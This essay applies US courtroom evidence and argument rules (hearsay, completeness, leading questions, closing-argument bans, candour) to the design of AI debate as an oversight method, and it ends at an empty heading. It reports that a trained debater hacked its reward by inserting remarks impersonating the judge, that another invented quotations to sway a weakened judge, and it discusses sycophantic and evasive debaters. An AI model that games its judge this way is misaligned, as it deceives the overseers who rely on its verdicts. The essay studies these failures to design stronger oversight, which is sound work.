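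The ban on hearsay has nearly thirty exceptions, most of which rest on the idea that some circumstances make a statement trustworthy. Someone who cries out in shock has had no time to invent a story. A patient has a reason to tell her doctor the truth, because her treatment depends on it. A dying person supposedly does not want to die having just lied. Sevier cites research that casts doubt on all three: stress distorts what people notice, patients admit to lying to their doctors, and approaching death often impairs memory and perception.

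The exception for patients' statements also covers someone who sees a doctor only to obtain an expert opinion for a lawsuit, even though the usual reason for honesty is weaker in that case. Sklansky explains that jurors need to hear what the patient told the doctor to understand the opinion. The drafters doubted that jurors would use the patient's statements for that purpose alone, so they admitted them without restriction.

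Rule 801 covers only statements by people. American courts have held that neither data generated by a computer nor a police dog's alert to drugs is hearsay. An AI debater's own assertions would presumably fall outside the rule too, although they raise much the same problem as hearsay. If Alice states a fact from memory, Bob cannot question whoever wrote the text she learned it from, and may be unable to find out who that was.

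### Whether jurors overvalue hearsay

Excluding hearsay can make verdicts more accurate only if jurors give it too much weight. Sklansky finds little evidence that they do and some suggestive evidence that they do not. The experiments broadly support him, although few can show how much weight the hearsay deserved.

Kovera, Park and Penrod (1992), in *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence*, came closest. They asked 162 students to decide whether a lawyer had helped a man charged with murder make up a defence. Every student watched a videotaped eyewitness describe two meetings between the lawyer and his client, and 130 of them also watched a hearsay witness report what a different eyewitness had told her. The graduate students playing the eyewitnesses testified from real memories of scenes from the film *Anatomy of a Murder*, which they had watched one day, two days or a week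 earlier. Those playing the hearsay witnesses watched a tape of an eyewitness's answers and repeated what they could after a day or a week. The researchers could therefore count how much each witness got right.

The mock jurors trusted hearsay less than eyewitness testimony. On nine-point scales, they rated the accuracy of eyewitnesses at 5.36 and of hearsay witnesses at 4.19, and the quality of their testimony at 5.27 and 4.05. These comparisons used only about forty of the students. The mock jurors could also tell better hearsay from worse. They rated the accuracy of hearsay witnesses who testified after a day at 4.69 and of those who testified after a week at 3.54, although nobody had told them about the delays. They were worse at judging eyewitnesses. The best eyewitness recalled 30 events correctly and the worst 11, but the mock jurors' ratings of their accuracy did not differ reliably.

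Some discount was justified. The hearsay witnesses recalled an average of 13 events after a day and fewer than 5 after a week, so most did much worse than the eyewitnesses. But ratings on a nine-point scale cannot be converted into numbers of events, so the study does not show whether the discount was large enough. Better hearsay also made no difference to the verdicts.

Kovera and colleagues describe two other experiments. Landsman and Rakos had mock jurors read trial transcripts containing hearsay of varying strength. Jurors rated strong hearsay as more important to their decision than weak hearsay, but those who read hearsay convicted no more often than those who read none. Miene and colleagues filmed a trial in which the eyewitness and the hearsay witness gave almost identical facts. Mock jurors convicted less often on the hearsay than on the eyewitness testimony, and adding hearsay to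 circumstantial evidence did not significantly raise convictions. Miene and colleagues concluded that jurors may even undervalue hearsay. That conclusion goes a little further than the results allow, because an experiment with too few participants can miss a real effect. Sklansky makes the same criticism of research on jury instructions.

Later studies asked whether jurors notice particular weaknesses in hearsay. According to Sevier, mock jurors discounted a statement more heavily when it had passed through two or three people, and when the original speaker could not have seen what he described. They also discounted it when an advocate seemed to be using hearsay to shield the speaker from cross-examination. Sevier acknowledges that jurors are imperfect, but these findings are hard to reconcile with a ban that assumes they cannot evaluate hearsay at all.

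The witnesses in the film experiment, however, were trying to remember accurately. A debater trained to win would learn to present a rumour as confidently as a first-hand report, which could remove the signs of poor memory that the mock jurors seem to have noticed.

The ban on hearsay may also have purposes that do not depend on jurors' mistakes. Sevier would base it on the dignity of letting people face and question their accusers, which matters little when two models dispute a fact. Sklansky mentions that the ban may also encourage advocates to produce better evidence. If the nurse cannot repeat what the porter said, the lawyer has to find the porter. This purpose suits AI debate because designers control the rewards. A debater that earned less for a second-hand report than for the original would learn to look for the original.

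### Source rules already in use in AI debate

The software that certified quotations for Michael and colleagues did roughly what Rule 901 would require, but it could not confirm that the quoted words were true. If a character in the story tells the police he was at home, a certified quotation proves that he said so, but the judge still has to work out whether he was lying.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave GPT-4o reference sources and had it cite them in its arguments. They recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. In 448 sessions the participants heard two debaters, and in another 448 they heard a single adviser who had an even chance of being assigned the wrong side. Final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with the single adviser. Because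 the models had references in both conditions, the citations cannot explain the difference. Accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate for people with mainstream views, and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points higher for sceptics.

The sessions with a single adviser suggest that citations do little to protect people from a wrong argument when no opponent challenges it. In 140 of these sessions, the participant started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The participant still had the right answer at the end of only 49.3% of them. In the debates, participants who started with the right answer abandoned it 12% to 20% of the time, depending on how confident they had been.

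The strictest rule about sources is in the judge's prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study that used competition-style mathematics problems. A solution could use standard definitions and facts from an undergraduate degree without proof. If it relied on a more advanced theorem, a paper or a blog post without proving the result in full, the judge had to mark it incorrect. The prompt also warned that cited results might not exist.

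This requirement is closer to Rule 702 than to the hearsay rule, because it lets Alice use an advanced result if she shows the reasoning behind it. But a solution that cites a real theorem without that reasoning loses even if its answer is right, so the judge must sometimes return a verdict that it has good reason to think is false.

In the study, one model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to play both debaters: Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of those votes she won, and Bob's was the rest. In the comparison runs, Alice submitted her solution to the same judge without an opponent.

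Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an approving Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob present, the judge's votes matched the truth for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Her peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate and 74.7% with it. A model rewarded directly for matching the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The improvement in peak accuracy is small, and the paper acknowledges that its statistics overstate how certain that improvement is. Preventing the collapse in accuracy is more useful, because nobody can pick the best moment to stop training when the problems have no answer key.

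The rule about outside results applied with and without Bob, so the experiment does not isolate the rule's effect. The rule was not enough by itself, because the judge still came to accept Alice's unjustified claims when she had no opponent.

The rule also restrained only Alice. In one set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. Bob then routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply improved the judge's verdicts. The transcript contains the problem and Alice's solution, so a program could check Bob's quotations from either by searching the original text, which would take less computation than a reply from Alice.

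### Accurate but selective quotation

A debater can pass all of these checks and still mislead the judge by leaving something out. Rahman and colleagues list selective evidence as one way a model more capable than its judge could manipulate the verdict.

Suppose Alice argues that the pump is safe after a restart. She quotes the manufacturer's test report, in which the engineers state that the pump resumed at the correct rate in all 200 trials. She leaves out their next sentence, where they explain that every trial used mains power and that on battery the pump sometimes resumed at the previous patient's rate. Although the quotation is genuine and the engineers ran the tests themselves using a sound method, the judge will wrongly conclude that the pump is safe after any restart.

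Courts address selective quotation through Rule 106, the rule of completeness. When one party introduces part of a statement, the opponent can require the immediate introduction of any other part, or any other statement, that the jury should in fairness consider with it. Since December 2023, the opponent can do this even if the missing part is hearsay, which prevents a party from quoting half of a conversation and then using the hearsay rule to keep out the other half. The 2023 amendment also extended the rule to unrecorded spoken statements.

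Bob could always quote the missing sentence in his own turn, but Rule 106 offers him two advantages over an ordinary reply. The judge sees the correction immediately, before Alice can argue from the misleading quotation, and the correction need not use up Bob's space. Michael and colleagues capped how much a debater could quote per turn, and the DeepMind study limited Bob to between 50 and 150 words. Under limits like these, a misleading quotation helps Alice even when Bob catches it, because he has to use some of his words to correct it. A debate format could instead let Bob mark the missing sentence, then have the software attach it to Alice's quotation and count the added words against her limit. This would give her a reason to quote fairly. A screener would have to reject excessive requests, because otherwise Bob could hide a damaging quotation in ten pages of context.

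This remedy works only if Bob can read the source. It is also less helpful when Alice chooses among documents rather than among passages in one document. Rule 106 covers other statements that the jury needs in order to understand the first one fairly, but it does not require Alice to present Bob's evidence for him.

An accurate quotation can be almost worthless as evidence when a debater selects it from several sources. Suppose there are ten independent test reports, each with a 70% chance of favouring the right answer. If a report picked at random favoured Alice, its likelihood ratio would be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. But if Alice chooses which report to quote, she is almost certain to find one in her favour if she is right, and has a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, of finding one if she is wrong. The likelihood ratio of her quotation is therefore about 1.03. A judge who assumes the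 report was picked at random would treat it as fairly strong evidence.

Now suppose Bob shows that only three of the ten reports favour Alice. The likelihood ratio becomes (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, in favour of Bob's answer. The judge needs the count far more than any single quotation, and a debate format could provide it by requiring each debater to list every report its search returned. Bob could check Alice's list by running the same search.

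## Leading and argumentative questions

A witness who saw an event can still give the lawyer's version of it if the lawyer's questions supply the answers. A question can also mislead the jury, whatever the witness replies. Trial judges therefore control how lawyers ask questions as well as what witnesses may say.

### Leading questions

A leading question suggests the answer the questioner wants. Suppose the nurse in the infusion pump case did look at the display. "The display read 50, didn't it?" is leading because it supplies the answer, while "What did the display read?" leaves the answer to her. A yes-or-no question is not always leading, since one like "Did you look at the display?" suggests neither answer.

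Under Rule 611(c), as printed in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, lawyers should not ask leading questions on direct examination, when they question a witness they called, except as necessary to develop the testimony. Judges should ordinarily allow leading questions on cross-examination and when a lawyer calls a hostile witness, the opposing party, or someone identified with the opposing party. The legal text *§ 20.08 Key Points* adds an exception for preliminary matters, such as a nurse's name and job.

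A leading question can replace the witness's account with the lawyer's. This risk is greater when the family's lawyer examines the nurse, because she has not yet told her story and probably wants to help him. If she simply agrees with him, the jury hears his account and cannot tell what she would have said unprompted. By the time the hospital's lawyer cross-examines her, she has given her own account and has some reason to resist his, so the jury can learn more from her agreement.

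Suppose a lawyer asks a witness to agree that the display read 50. A friendly witness might say yes 90% of the time if it did and 45% of the time if it did not, so her "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 2. A reluctant witness might say yes 50% of the time if it did and 5% of the time if it did not. She agrees less often, but her "yes" is stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10.

*§ 20.08 Key Points* says that the rule rests on an assumption about suggestibility, and that the word "ordinarily" covers cases where the assumption fails. Suppose the family's lawyer calls the hospital's director, and the hospital's own lawyer then "cross-examines" him. The rule's drafters called this cross-examination "in form only and not in fact". The New York State Bar Association quotes that phrase while complaining that some trial judges have made the opposite mistake, refusing to let lawyers lead witnesses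 who really were adverse. Appeal courts have let those rulings stand.

### Other objections to a question

Rule 611 does not list any other kind of improper question. Under Rule 611(a), trial judges should exercise reasonable control over questioning so that it helps to establish the truth, avoids wasting time and protects witnesses from harassment. The drafters' note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010) explains that detailed rules would be "neither desirable nor feasible". Trial lawyers nevertheless share a set of customary objections, which also apply on cross-examination.

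| Objection | What is wrong with the question | Example put to the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative | It makes the lawyer's argument instead of asking for a fact | "Do you really expect the jury to believe you could read that display from the corridor?" |
| Assumes facts not in evidence | It treats as settled something that no evidence has established | "Why did you ignore the alarm?", when nobody has testified that an alarm sounded |
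| Compound | It asks two things at once, so one answer is ambiguous | "Did you check the display and call the doctor?" |
| Misstates testimony | It changes what the witness said | "You told us the display read 500. Who set it?", when she said 50 |
| Asked and answered | It repeats a question that the witness has already answered | "Once more, what did the display read?" |

A question that assumes a fact is more dangerous than one that only leads. If a lawyer asks a nurse "You ignored the alarm, didn't you?", she can reject the claim by saying no. If the lawyer asks "Did you tell the doctor that you had ignored the alarm?", she concedes that she ignored it whether she answers yes or no. She has to challenge the question's assumption instead, which takes more presence of mind and may look evasive.

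### Whether wording changes what witnesses report

The best-known evidence that wording matters comes from Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. They then asked nine of the students how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and asked the other 36 the same question with one of four other verbs, nine students to each verb.

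| Verb | Average estimate (miles per hour) |
|---|---|
| Smashed | 40.8 |
| Collided | 39.3 |
| Bumped | 38.1 |
| Hit | 34.0 |
| Contacted | 31.8 |

The students had little idea of the true speeds. Four of the films showed crashes staged at known speeds, and the students' average estimate was 37.7 miles per hour for a crash at 20 and 36.1 for one of the crashes at 40.

Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment to test whether the verb had changed what the students remembered or only which number they gave when unsure. They showed a film of one accident to three groups of 50 students. They asked one group the "smashed" question, another the "hit" question, and the third nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group with no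 speed question. Students in the "smashed" group were more likely to report glass even when their speed estimates were similar to those in the "hit" group, so the verb seemed to do more than raise the estimate.

Later researchers have struggled to reproduce the effect on speed. *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?* (Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg, 2024) reports three online experiments in which 1,204 people watched a short video of a crash. Two experiments compared "smashed" with "hit", the third compared "smashed" with "contacted", and none found a reliable overall difference in the speed estimates. The participants did understand the words differently. When those in the third experiment imagined a separate accident, they thought "smashed" implied about 59 miles per hour and "contacted" about 18. Holmes and colleagues list three earlier studies that also found no effect,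 and others that found it only in certain settings or age groups.

People who wrote shorter descriptions of the crash before the speed question were more likely to show the expected effect. That would make sense if weak memories are easier to influence, but the analysis was exploratory. Holmes and colleagues used a single video and did not include the follow-up question about broken glass a week later. Rolf Zwaan, who is leading a replication in about 20 languages, reports in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* that Loftus now recalls the students may have heard glass breaking, which complicates the glass result.

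The speed experiment is therefore weak support for a ban on leading questions. There is stronger evidence for the broader finding that misleading information after an event can alter people's memories of it. *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2025) describes this finding as robust, although researchers still disagree about how the effect works. The case for the rule also does not depend entirely on memory, because a friendly witness with a perfect memory might still agree to a slightly wrong answer to be helpful.

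### Insinuation and the jury

An insinuating question can influence the jury even if the witness denies the insinuation or the witness's lawyer objects. In a mock-jury experiment published in 1990, 105 people read about a rape trial in which the cross-examiner's question implied something bad about the reputation of either the victim or an expert witness. Depending on the version, the witness admitted it, the witness denied it, or the witness's lawyer objected. The question did not affect ratings of the victim's credibility, but it significantly reduced ratings of the expert's, even when the expert denied the implication or the judge sustained the objection.

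A likely explanation is that jurors assume a lawyer has grounds for asking. Courts do expect a cross-examiner to have a good-faith basis for the facts that a question implies, so the assumption is generally reasonable, but it misleads jurors when the lawyer has no such basis. A sustained objection can make matters worse because the witness then doesn't answer the accusation. The experiment was small, averaging fewer than 20 people per condition, and the different results for the victim and the expert make it hard to say when insinuation works. Still, it suggests that a trial judge who waits for an objection may be acting too late.

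Substantive cross-examination can also help jurors. *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Austin and Kovera in which scientifically informed cross-examination helped mock jurors notice flaws in a study, such as a missing control group.

Pompedda and colleagues used GPT-4o, now an old model, as the mock juror. The model read 14 versions of a case that turned on whether a bullet came from the defendant's gun. It gave 400 verdicts on each version, half of them after reading an official report on the validity of such forensic comparisons. Half the versions included a cross-examination of the firearms expert, which lowered the model's ratings of the probability of guilt and of the evidence's scientific credibility. Official scientific reviews have questioned whether examiners can match bullets to guns reliably,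 so the model had good reason to lower its ratings. The experiment does not show whether an equally confident cross-examination with no factual basis would have had the same effect.

In the Google DeepMind study, Bob's invented quotations easily swayed the weakened judge, which suggests that it might. A lawyer would object that Bob was misstating the testimony.

### Cross-examination in AI debate

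Researchers introduced cross-examination to AI debate to stop debaters from changing what they meant. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics problems before a judge who did not know the answer. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In early free-form debates, even able judges who spent about an hour could not choose reliably. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or reply with another question.

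The researchers tried narrowing each round to one disputed claim, but this exposed a problem with ambiguity. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Alice says there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, her second count is correct, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, she can add the counts, but the second should be one. Alice can choose whichever meaning protects the step that Bob attacks.

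In the physics debates, a debater argued that water would spill from a tub when trapped air escaped from a floating iceberg, because the iceberg's "displacement" would increase. The displacement of the ice alone would increase, but the total displacement of the ice and air would not, and water would spill only if the total increased. The honest debater didn't have enough space and attention to explain that the argument had switched between these two meanings.

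Under the proposed rule, Bob can choose an earlier statement by Alice and write a question about it of up to 200 characters. The system restores a copy of Alice as she was immediately after making the statement, and the copy answers in up to 200 characters. Bob may show this exchange to the debate judge in place of an argument. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless Bob shows the exchange.

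The copy does not know which step Bob will attack, and it cannot communicate with other copies. If copies consistently answer that "between" excludes 5, Bob attacks the second count. If they consistently answer that it includes 5, he attacks the addition. If their answers differ, he shows the judge the contradiction. If a copy refuses to commit to an answer, Bob can rephrase the question or show the judge the evasion. Barnes and colleagues hoped this would be enough, but acknowledged that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

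Courts try to achieve something similar through Rule 615, which lets a party have witnesses excluded from the courtroom so that they don't hear each other's testimony and adapt their own. But a judge can't make a witness forget the questions she has already answered.

Barnes and colleagues report a proof that cross-examination substantially extends the theoretical power of debate, from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the problems whose answers a computer can check in exponential time with the help of a proof that may be exponentially long. The judge could never read a proof of that length, but Bob can ask separate copies of Alice about small parts of it. To avoid contradicting each other, the copies must all answer from the same complete proof, and Bob can then look for its flaw.

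The theoretical result assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, so that Bob can predict the copies' answers. In practice, Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples but gave no accuracy figures. They also worried that cross-examination would make training unstable, because each debater would need to be predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to an opponent that is the same model.

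A witness can also be consistent and wrong. In one experiment, most eyewitnesses who had received feedback after identifying a suspect admitted under cross-examination that it might have influenced their recollections. But watching the cross-examination did not help people tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Copies of an AI debater that share a mistaken belief would give the same wrong answer every time, so cross-examination is more useful against a debater that changes its story than against one that is sincerely wrong.

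### Which rules fit when the witness is a debater

On the usual reasoning, Bob should be free to ask a copy of Alice leading questions, because she has already made her statement and the copy shares her interest in winning. If Alice could question her own earlier copy, she should not be allowed to lead it, because a question like "You meant the total displacement, didn't you?" would tell the copy what she now needs it to have meant.

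This reasoning depends on the copy resisting suggestion, but language models often agree with whoever is questioning them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic copy might accept Bob's false description of its own argument. Readers of Barnes and colleagues' post discussed a related problem, that copies could avoid contradicting each other by answering yes to every yes-or-no question. One reader suggested reversing the question at random. Bob might ask one copy whether "between" includes 5 and another whether it excludes 5. Two answers of yes would expose a contradiction, but the judge should not assume dishonesty, since the cause might be sycophancy.

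Designers can test whether leading questions are safe by putting different versions of a question to fresh copies of the same debater. On questions with known answers, they could compare a neutral wording with a leading one and with one that assumes something false. If the leading version produced more false concessions than the neutral one, they should restrict leading questions even in cross-examination.

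Leading questions from the debate judge may be the most dangerous. Some debate formats let the judge question the debaters, much as Rule 614 lets a trial judge question witnesses. A question such as "So the battery is the cause, isn't it?" shows both debaters what the judge already believes, and they have a reason to agree because the judge determines their reward. A neutral question would reveal less of the judge's view.

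The objection to repeated questions matters more in AI debate than in court. Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask copies of its opponent the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show. This helps to expose contradictions, but it can also make an honest debater look inconsistent. If an honest copy words its answer badly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one bad answer in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Banning repetition would remove the check on consistency, so it would be better to show the judge all ten answers or a tally of them. A single odd answer among ten suggests a slip, while an even split suggests that the debater has no fixed meaning.

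Rule 613(b) also protects witnesses by ordinarily barring a lawyer from introducing outside evidence of a witness's inconsistent statement until the witness has had a chance to explain or deny it. A debate format could similarly attach a short explanation from Alice to any contradiction that Bob presents.

The remaining objections carry over with small changes. A compound question squeezes two answers into 200 characters, so a screener could split it in two. Software could prevent Bob from misstating Alice's words by making him link to the passage he is asking about. Argumentative questions are less of a problem, because Bob is an advocate and may argue in his own turn. But if questions don't count against his word limit, he could use them to make extra arguments, so the limit should cover them.

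The objection to assumed facts may be the most useful. Trial lawyers already follow a similar practice for tactical reasons. *Avoiding the Wrecking Ball of a Disastrous Cross Examination* advises them to base each question on the witness's earlier statements, a document or common sense, so that they can challenge an unexpected answer. Designers of AI debate could require Bob to identify a source for every factual premise in his questions.

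### Removing a false premise from a question

Suppose Alice correctly argues that the infusion pump can deliver the wrong dose after a restart. She cites twelve incidents in the hospital's log in which the rate changed by itself. Bob has no evidence against them, so he asks an earlier copy of Alice, "Why did you count the nurses' typing errors as pump failures?" There were no typing errors, but the copy cannot answer directly without conceding that there were.

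Alice or a screener objects that the question assumes a fact not in evidence, because no typing error appears in the log or elsewhere in the debate. Bob asks instead, "Did a nurse press any key between the restart and the change of rate?" The copy answers that the log records every key press and shows none in that period.

| What happens | What the debate judge sees |
|---|---|
| Nobody objects, and the copy accepts the premise | Bob's original question and the reply "The pump should have rejected those entries", which looks like an admission |
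| Nobody objects, and the copy rejects the premise | Bob's original question and a denial |
| Alice objects after the judge has read the question | Bob's original question, Alice's objection and an instruction to disregard the question |
| Alice or a screener objects before the judge reads it | Only the repaired question and its answer |

The second and third rows resemble the denial and the sustained objection that failed to protect the expert in the 1990 experiment. The fourth row avoids this problem and is easier to arrange in AI debate than in a courtroom, because the questioning already happens out of the judge's sight.

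Bob loses nothing he was entitled to. If nurses had mistyped some of the entries, the answer to the repaired question would have revealed it. The screener can screen a question without knowing whether its premise is true. It can list what each possible answer would concede and check whether the debate or its sources support every item. Premises contained in a single word are harder to catch. If Bob asks how the nurses "mishandled" the restart, the screener has to notice that the verb assumes they were at fault.

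## What lawyers may not say in opening and closing

American courts generally allow lawyers to argue only in closing, after the jury has heard the evidence, so a lawyer who asks an argumentative question is arguing too early. Even in closing, courts forbid several kinds of appeals to the jury.

### Previewing the evidence

In the infusion pump case, the family's lawyer could open by saying, "The nurse will testify that the display read 50," but he could not add, "That shows how little this hospital cares about its patients." According to U.S. Courts' *Differences Between Opening Statements & Closing Arguments*, lawyers must wait until jurors have heard the evidence before trying to persuade them of its overall significance.

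An early argument could colour everything the jurors hear later, and they have no evidence yet to test it against. The promised evidence may also never reach them. The nurse may say something different on the stand, or the trial judge may exclude the pump's log, but the jurors will still remember what the lawyer told them. *Beginning the Trial Without Becoming an Outlaw* (Crump, 2026) describes *Arizona v. Washington*, in which a defence lawyer told the jury about inadmissible material in his opening and the trial judge declared a mistrial. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1978.

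Lawyers also may not use an opening to teach the jury the law. In another of Crump's cases, a defence lawyer who planned to call no witnesses wanted to explain the presumption of innocence in his opening. The trial judge refused to let him give an opening at all, and an appeal court agreed.

Courts differ on when an opening statement becomes an argument. *Opening Statements*, a chapter written for defence lawyers, explains that some courts let lawyers state the inferences they will later ask for but not argue for them, while others allow much more. Temple Law School's *Opening Statement v. Argument* says the case law lacks even meaningful definitions. Crump contrasts a federal court that condemned a prosecutor for calling the defendant a "cold-blooded murderer" with a Missouri court that let a lawyer accuse a doctor of playing "Russian roulette" with a patient's health. He thinks both remarks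 should be allowed if the lawyer has evidence to support them.

Courts are clearer about accuracy. In one drug case, prosecutors showed the jury a chart of who supplied whom. Its lines linked the defendant to two people who testified that she had never supplied them with crack cocaine. An appeal court reversed her conviction.

Trial lawyers often repeat that between 30% and 75% of jurors decide by the end of the openings, and they attribute the figure to a famous study, *The American Jury*. An editor's note to Crump's article calls the attribution a fabrication. Hans Zeisel, who co-wrote the study, said that it did not cover the question. The study did find that the first vote in the jury room almost always matched the verdict. The fear that openings decide cases is therefore a weaker reason for the rule than its popularity suggests.

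There is less reason to delay argument in a written AI debate than in a trial. Lawyers may need days to present the evidence behind an opening, but Alice can put a certified quotation next to the sentence that relies on it. The rule against promising evidence that never appears is more useful. If Alice writes in her first turn that the manufacturer's tests prove the pump is safe, the software could hold back that sentence until she supplies the tests.

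### What a closing may and may not say

Lawyers have a great deal of freedom in closing argument. They can draw inferences, use analogies, attack a witness's credibility and arrange the evidence into a story. The family's lawyer may argue that the rate changed when nobody had pressed a key, so the pump must have changed it, and he may compare the pump to a car that accelerates by itself. He may also return to the nurse's testimony five times and barely mention the engineer who contradicted her. The hospital's lawyer is expected to fill in what the family's lawyer leaves out.

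The main bans concern what a lawyer adds to the evidence or asks jurors to put in its place.

| Ban | Example from the pump case |
|---|---|
| Facts outside the record | "This pump has hurt patients in three other hospitals", when no witness mentioned them |
| Personal belief, or vouching for a witness | "I've done this for thirty years, and I know that nurse is telling the truth" |
| Asking jurors to put themselves in a party's place | "What would you want if it were your child in that bed?" |
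| Appeals to passion | "Make these people suffer the way they made this family suffer" |
| Misstating the law or the burden of proof | "The hospital never proved its pump was safe, so you must find for the family" |

When a lawyer states a fact outside the record, the jury hears it without an oath, a source or any chance for the other side to cross-examine. Vouching creates a similar problem, because jurors may suspect that the lawyer knows more than the evidence showed. A lawyer's claim to be certain is also poor evidence, because any lawyer could make it in any case. Likewise, an AI debater rewarded for winning could learn to write "I am certain" in every debate.

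Lawyers call the third kind of appeal the golden rule argument. It asks jurors to decide as if they were one of the parties, an outlook that would disqualify someone from serving on the jury. Courts apply the ban most strictly to arguments about how much money to award. An appeal to passion invites a decision on an improper ground, the first of the two kinds of unfair prejudice under Rule 403.

Misstating the law can change the question that jurors think they are answering. According to the defendant's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2023) in a Georgia death penalty case, the prosecutor told jurors that a statute required death, then pretended to rip the section out of the book to show what choosing a life sentence would do. Other misstatements are subtler. A prosecutor who compares the evidence to a jigsaw with a few pieces missing may be telling jurors how much proof is enough. In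 a 2012 California decision quoted by Alexi, a legal research company, the court allowed a jigsaw comparison in an opening because the prosecutor used it only to explain what an opening is for.

Debaters in AI debate may misstate the burden of proof. If Alice and Bob defend different answers, Bob may argue that the judge should choose his because Alice has failed to prove hers. That follows only if Alice has the burden of proof. If the judge's task is to pick the more probable answer, a weak case for Alice's answer does not make Bob's right. The judge needs to know which standard applies, and a screener could remove any sentence that misstates it.

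### Time limits and the last word

Massachusetts gives each side 15 minutes for its opening in a criminal trial, according to JR McCarthy Law's *Opening Statements in Massachusetts Criminal Trials* (2023). In North Carolina, trial judges have wide discretion over how long openings last, according to the UNC School of Government. Its manual for defence lawyers states that the U.S. Constitution guarantees a closing argument but not an opening statement.

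The party with the burden of proof usually speaks first. In closing it often speaks last too, which partly makes up for having to prove its case. Some states have used the right to speak last as an incentive. In Florida in the 1970s, a defendant who called no witnesses except himself could give both the first and the last closing argument.

AI debates usually give the two sides equal space, which is appropriate because neither has the burden of proof. The designer still has to choose who goes first. Software can vary the order from one debate to the next, or show the same debate to different judges in different orders, which no trial court can do.

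### What happens when a lawyer breaks the rules

As with improper evidence, the opposing lawyer can object to improper argument, and the judge can tell the jury to disregard it or, in the worst cases, declare a mistrial. A losing defendant can also appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Darden v. Wainwright* (1986) shows that these remedies may achieve little.

In September 1973, a man robbed a Florida furniture store, killed the owner's husband and shot a teenager who came to help. Prosecutors charged Willie Darden, who was on a weekend release from prison. The jurors were supposed to decide only whether Darden had committed the crimes. In closing, one prosecutor told them he was personally convinced that Darden was a murderer. The other said that Darden should not be out of his cell without a leash, and that he wished someone had blown Darden's face off with a shotgun.

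Every court that reviewed the closing condemned it, but the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The majority held that the remarks had not "so infected the trial with unfairness" that the conviction violated due process. The prosecutors had not misstated the evidence, and some of their language responded to the defence's closing, which had called the killer an animal. The trial judge had told the jurors that lawyers' arguments are not evidence. The majority also thought that the evidence of guilt was strong and that Darden's lawyers had made effective use of their chance to speak last.

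Justice Blackmun, writing for the dissenters, disputed nearly all of this. The case depended heavily on two eyewitnesses, and he doubted both identifications. The owner had identified Darden at a hearing where he was apparently the only black man in the room. Blackmun also saw no sign that speaking last had helped the defense, since the jury convicted Darden.

Darden's lawyers objected only at the end of the prosecutor's series of remarks about wanting him dead, and the trial judge overruled the objection. One of the lawyers later testified that he had stayed silent on purpose. He knew this prosecutor would become more vehement if nobody stopped him, and he hoped the prosecutor would go far enough to get a conviction overturned on appeal.

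AI debate could create the same incentive if a serious violation entitled the other side to a new debate. Removing the remark and penalising the debater who made it would be safer. The penalty should not depend on whether the remark changed the result. Under the test in *Darden*, improper remarks are least likely to lead to a reversal when the other evidence is strong. A debater trained under such a test could learn to make improper remarks whenever it was winning, and might then make them in close debates too.

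### Duties of candour

Lawyers also owe duties that apply even if no opponent notices a violation. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court, or offering evidence they know is false. A lawyer who learns that important evidence she offered was false must take steps to correct it, which may include telling the court. She must also disclose binding legal authority that directly hurts her client if the other side has missed it, but she has no general duty to volunteer harmful facts.

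If a lawyer asks a judge for an emergency order without the opponent present, however, Rule 3.3 requires her to disclose all the material facts she knows, including the unfavourable ones. By contrast, the experiments that replaced two debaters with a single adviser removed the opponent but left the adviser free to argue for a wrong answer.

A duty of candour is hard to reconcile with experiments that assign a debater the wrong answer. A lawyer who knows her client is guilty can still argue that the prosecution has failed to prove it, because she can seek an acquittal without claiming that he is innocent. But a debater defending one of two answers has to assert that its answer is correct. Irving and colleagues' original game avoids this conflict by letting both debaters choose what to argue for.

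To enforce this rule, a designer would need some evidence of what the debater knows. The designer could ask the original question of a copy of the debater that has no incentive to win. If the copy consistently gave the answer the debater was arguing against, the debater's confident assertions would look dishonest. The test could miss a model that gives the same false answer in both settings.

### Evidence that improper closings and large requests work

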